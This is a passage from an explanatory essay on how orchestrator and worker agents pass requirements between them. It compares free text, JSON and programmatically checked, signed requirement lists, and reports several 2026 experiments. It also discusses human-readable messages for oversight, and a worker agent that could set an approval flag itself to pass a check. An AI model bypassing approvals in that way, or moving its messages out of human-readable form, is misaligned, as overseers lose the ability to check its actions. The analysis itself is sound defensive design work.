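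Many of the failures described in earlier sections also had little to do with the limits of language. The orchestrator that never passed on "file_data" could have done so in one word. English can express "microcontrollers, at most $40,000", but it is hard to get the sender to write it. The argument about training is more persuasive, because a model that had practised delegation might better anticipate what a worker lacks. That would be a reason to change the training, but the agents could still use English.

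A more radical proposal is for models to exchange their internal states directly. Pham and colleagues tried a version of this in 2023 with models that debated a question. In place of each word, a model sent a blend of the numerical codes for all the candidate words, weighted by their probabilities. The receiver can then detect that two answers had similar probabilities, which a single word would hide. In a handoff, such a message might convey that "chips" meant processors.

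Models from different companies represent information differently, so they would need translation to exchange internal states directly, and A2A exists largely to connect agents whose owners don't reveal how they work. Direct exchange would suit copies of the same model better. Even then, the worker would receive the orchestrator's mistakes along with its knowledge, and if the manager never stated a budget, the orchestrator's internal state would not contain it.

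The strongest reply is that people need to be able to read the messages. Zhou and colleagues accept that human language makes agents easier to interpret and supervise. Sun and colleagues could show that a handoff had turned a required approval into "a formality" because they could read the phrase. If the agents had exchanged lists of numbers, the firm's lawyers could not have checked whether their condition had reached the worker, and an investigator would have struggled to tell whether the brief was bad or the worker had misread it.

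Readable messages, however, protect a user only if a person or a monitoring program reads them, and the manager in the vending-machine example may never see the brief. In less important handoffs, such as those for sorting search results, two copies of a model could exchange internal states at little risk, as long as spending limits, approvals and permissions were still sent in words that the manager and the lawyers could check.

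## Typed and signed requirement lists tested against free text

Fixed fields make a message easier for software to read, but they prevent mistakes only if something checks the finished work against them. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested structure and checking separately. They gave agents the same requests and had the orchestrator pass on the requirements as free text, as JSON (a text format with named fields) or as a list of conditions that a program could check. They fixed their main hypotheses and analysis methods before running any model. With the small model they studied most, JSON alone made little difference, while checking prevented most violations.

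### One request and its checks

The researchers wrote 48 artificial office requests. Each had three settings to decide, two mandatory requirements, some preferences, and distractions such as a rule from a withdrawn draft. In one, agents had to decide whether to turn on administrator rights, a security review and a vendor's network access. Administrator rights required the review, and the vendor's access had to be off if the review was on. The requester preferred to have the rights and the vendor's access on and the review off.

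Only the orchestrator read the request. One worker chose the first two settings, another chose the third, and an agent called the merger combined their proposals. Suppose the first worker turns on administrator rights and therefore the review, while the second turns on the vendor's access because the requester prefers it. Each proposal makes sense on its own, but together they break the second requirement. Every request contained a requirement like this, which neither worker could satisfy alone.

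With free text or plain JSON, the merger's decision took effect unchecked. In the checked list, the orchestrator paired each requirement, copied word for word, with a condition in a small formal language:

```
{
  "source_quote": "If 'security_review' is 1, then 'vendor_vpn' must be 0.",
  "predicate": {
    "op": "implies",
    "if":   {"op": "eq", "variable": "security_review", "value": 1},
    "then": {"op": "eq", "variable": "vendor_vpn", "value": 0}
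  }
}
```

Here 1 means on, 0 means off and "eq" means "equals". An ordinary program dropped any item whose quote did not appear in the request. It later tested the merger's decision against every remaining condition. With the review and the vendor's access both on, the condition above is false, so the program would send the decision back with the quoted requirement. The merger could then turn off the vendor's access. The merger had only one chance to correct a decision, and if the correction also failed, the system took no action.

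### Fewer violations without better decisions

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B when nobody interfered with the messages. "No decision" includes refusals and a few technical failures.

| Handoff | Correct decision | Violation committed | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| JSON | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| JSON, checked by a language model | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
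| Checked list, unsigned | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| Checked list, signed | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| Perfect list, signed and checked | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

JSON led to three fewer violations than free text in 48 requests, which could easily be chance. The checked lists cut violations to seven, but the signed list produced the same number of correct decisions as plain JSON. The list did not help the merger choose well either, since 64.6% of its first decisions with the unsigned list broke a requirement. Violations fell because the checks detected bad decisions and refused those that the merger could not repair. That is valuable for access rights or payments, but someone still has to deal with the refused requests.

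Most of the reduction in violations did not require a formal list. When a language model read the JSON and judged the decision, violations fell to nine. But when Chen and colleagues had a model judge the decisions made with signed lists, its rate of objecting to correct decisions was 43 percentage points higher than the program's, on 28 decisions. Using a model as the checker also raised token use by 52% over plain JSON, compared with 22% for the unsigned list.

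The researchers then added an agent that shortened each handoff to at most 120 words. Violations with free text rose from 30 to 36, while those with the signed list stayed at seven. The shortening agent had instructions to keep the message's format, so a less careful summariser might have damaged more lists. The program would have rejected a damaged signed list, because it accepted no changes, even harmless ones.

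In two other model families, signed lists did slightly worse than plain JSON. On 36 requests, gpt-oss-20b committed one violation with JSON and four with signed lists, while gemma-4-12b committed three with JSON and six with signed lists. These differences are small, and the researchers did not test whether they could be due to chance. The share of correct decisions fell more sharply, from 97% to 64% for gpt-oss-20b and from 92% to 78% for gemma-4-12b. For eight of the 36 requests, gpt-oss-20b never produced a usable list.

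These two models already handled JSON well, so a checker had few mistakes to catch, and translating each requirement into a formal condition introduced new mistakes. In a small trial with GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, JSON led to no violations in 12 requests, and the signed list led to one. Chen and colleagues did not test a flagship model, so the large improvement with Qwen3-8B is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

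### Mistakes in the list itself

The program can only enforce what the orchestrator wrote. Qwen3-8B's lists included 85.1% of the real requirements (recall), and 70.4% of the items they listed matched a real requirement (precision). The most common error was listing a preference as a requirement, which accounted for 54 of the 139 items that passed the program's initial checks.

In the access request, an orchestrator that made all three preferences mandatory would require administrator rights to be on and the review to be off. Administrator rights require the review, so no decision could satisfy the list and the system would always refuse. If the list instead omits a requirement, the program lets a violation through. Checking the quotes does not reveal that a preference was wrongly made mandatory, because the sentence stating the preference is also in the request.

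When the researchers replaced the orchestrator's list with a perfect one from their answer key, violations fell to zero, as expected, because an exact check against a complete and correct list cannot pass a violation. The rise in correct decisions, from 43.8% to 60.4%, is more informative. It shows that errors in the lists had prevented a correct decision in about one request in six. The merger still failed to find an acceptable decision in 39.6% of requests, even though the access request has only eight possible decisions and four of them satisfy both requirements. For requests this small, a program could have tried every combination.

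A digital signature is a code computed from the text with a secret key, and it no longer matches if someone changes the text afterwards. Signatures therefore protected the lists in transit, but a list in which the orchestrator had written a wrong requirement still had a valid signature. Similarly, the audience lists that Wang and colleagues tested prevented leaks only while their permissions were correct.

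Chen and colleagues later designed a set of checks to run before signing. One blocks signing if the list does not cover every sentence containing a word such as "must", "only" or "never". Another blocks it if the list makes something mandatory but the quoted sentence contains no such word. In the recorded runs without interference, the checks would have cut violations from 14.6% to zero for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 2.8% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to zero for gemma-4-12b.

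For Qwen3-8B, the checks refused 22 of the 48 requests. Seven of these would have ended in violations, 11 had already ended without a decision, and only four would have ended correctly. However, the same software generated all the requests, and their requirements used the words that the checks look for. The vending-machine manager's request, which includes the phrase "once legal is happy", contains none of those words.

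### A schema is also a text to interpret

Before the first run, Chen and colleagues had to rename ambiguous fields in their own format. "Obligations" became "settings_to_decide", perhaps because a model could have taken it to mean the requirements. "Domain", which could mean a subject area, became "allowed_values". The first trial run still failed. The instructions included sample messages labelled with the names of their formats, and Qwen3-8B copied these labels into its answers. The software could not read any of the checker model's verdicts until the researchers changed the software to accept the extra label.

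Field names can also affect a model's accuracy even when their meaning is clear. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gave small models school mathematics problems and named one field in the required answer either "steps" or a full instruction to solve the problem step by step. The longer name raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 81% to 89% but lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B from 60% to 48%.

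A field's description can override the main instructions. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) asked models to sort short messages into four categories with invented names. The main instructions defined the categories correctly, but the field's description swapped the definitions. Accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 100% to 73% for GPT-5.5, but did not fall for GPT-5.4. A developer could cause the same conflict by changing what counts as "approved" in an orchestrator's instructions and forgetting to update the description of the approval field. Lin recommends keeping each definition in one place.

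A model can also follow the format but fill it with the wrong content. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, had four models turn 300 restaurant orders into JSON. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, always produced the required format. It got the order right in 83.0% of cases when the instructions described the schema and 81.3% when software enforced it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

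When a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, Qwen3-30B ordered avocado on both. It also accepted pineapple on a burger, which the menu did not offer. Li recommends checking every order against the menu and safety rules before carrying it out. That would catch the pineapple but not the extra avocado, because two bowls with avocado are a valid order. A checker would have to compare the order with what the customer said to catch that mistake.

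### What prompt optimization measures

*MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) reports a result that seems to favour structured messages more strongly. Bai and Shi studied prompt optimization, in which software rewrites each agent's standing instructions, tries the new versions on practice tasks and keeps those that score better. Teams of agents running on the small model Qwen3.5-9B solved programming problems and answered questions that required several facts. The agents wrote to one another in free prose, in prose under set headings, or in JSON with limited choices for some values. The table gives average accuracy before and after optimization with two methods, GEPA and MIPRO.

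| Messages | Before | After GEPA | After MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 21.1% | 22.8% | 21.3% |
| Set headings | 18.6% | 21.0% | 23.4% |
| JSON | 17.9% | 22.1% | 24.1% |

GEPA raised accuracy by 1.6 points with free prose and 4.3 points with JSON, before rounding. JSON gained more partly because it started lower. After GEPA, agents using JSON were still slightly less accurate than those using free prose.

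With MIPRO, JSON led by nearly three points. Much of that lead comes from one of the eight combinations of task and team design, where accuracy rose from 28% to 48%. Without that combination, the lead is about one point. A developer who switches agents to JSON should therefore probably revise their instructions at the same time, but the experiment does not establish that structured messages make agents more accurate. It also does not test whether a message preserves a user's requirements.

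### Delegating only what can be verified

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an orchestrator delegates a task only if it can precisely verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the orchestrator divides the task until each part can be verified with an available check, such as an automated test. They also suggest adding a field to A2A that specifies the evidence a worker must supply. A worker that cannot supply it would decline the job before starting.

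The paper proposes this framework but does not test it, though it would address some of the failures in earlier experiments. If the orchestrators in *AppSci-Bench* that left out the "file_data" field had required a successful run on one sample attachment, the programs would have failed that test, which would probably have revealed the missing name.

However, parts that pass verification separately can still fail when combined. In Chen and colleagues' requests, each worker's choice could be acceptable alone but conflict with the other's. Two orders can each stay within a shared budget but exceed it together. Someone has to keep track of the conditions that span several parts and test the combined result against them.

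Some work is also hard to divide into checkable parts. Tomašev and colleagues say that open-ended research is hard to verify and requires either a trusted worker or expensive oversight. They add that people can disagree about subjective work even with precise criteria, and propose panels to settle such disputes. Research is one of the most common jobs given to workers, so an orchestrator that applied the principle strictly would have to do much of it itself.

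The principle is more practical for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or placing an order, because their preconditions are often easy to state. Tomašev and colleagues exempt short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, where arranging verification could take more effort than the task is worth.

### The vending-machine request as a checked list

The manager's request can be rewritten in the same form, with each phrase next to a condition that a program could test.

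| Quoted wording | Condition for the program | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "the chips we need" | every part number is on the control board's parts list | whether the manager meant these parts |
| "under budget" | the total price, with delivery, is at most $40,000 | whether $40,000 is the real budget |
| "the shortlist" | the list names three to five suppliers | whether they are good suppliers |
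| "the client" | the email goes to the hospital's purchasing office | whether the manager meant the hospital |
| "once legal is happy" | no email goes out before the legal department approves this version of the list | whether the lawyers read it carefully |

All five quotes appear in the manager's sentence, so they would pass the quote check whatever conditions the orchestrator attached to them. For example, the program would accept "the client" paired with the university's address. Translation is also harder here than in the experiment, because the experiment's requests named every setting and its possible values, while the manager's sentence does not include the hospital, the parts list or the budget figure.

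One check that Chen and colleagues designed to run before signing would catch an invented budget. It requires any limit on a total to appear as a number in the quoted sentence, and "keep it under budget" contains no number. The program would not sign the list, and if it reported which item failed, the orchestrator could ask for the figure. A developer who wanted the orchestrator to take the figure from a budget file could require a quote from that file instead. For high-stakes requests, Chen and colleagues recommend having the user confirm the list. The manager could then spot the university's address or a wrong limit in a few seconds.

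The lawyers' approval fits the formal language well:

```
if email_sent = 1, then legal_approved = 1
```

But in the experiment the agents chose the value of every setting. A worker that could set "legal_approved" itself might enter 1 by mistake and pass the check, so the program should take the value from a record that only the legal department can change. The record also has to identify the approved version, or the worker could add a supplier after approval. The program has to run the check before the email goes out.

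"Find suppliers" is the hardest task to fit into this format. The first five names in a trade directory could meet every condition in the table. The orchestrator could ask for more evidence, such as a written price and a delivery date from each supplier, and a program could check that these exist. But the program could not determine whether the worker had overlooked a better supplier, so someone who knows the market would still have to read the list.
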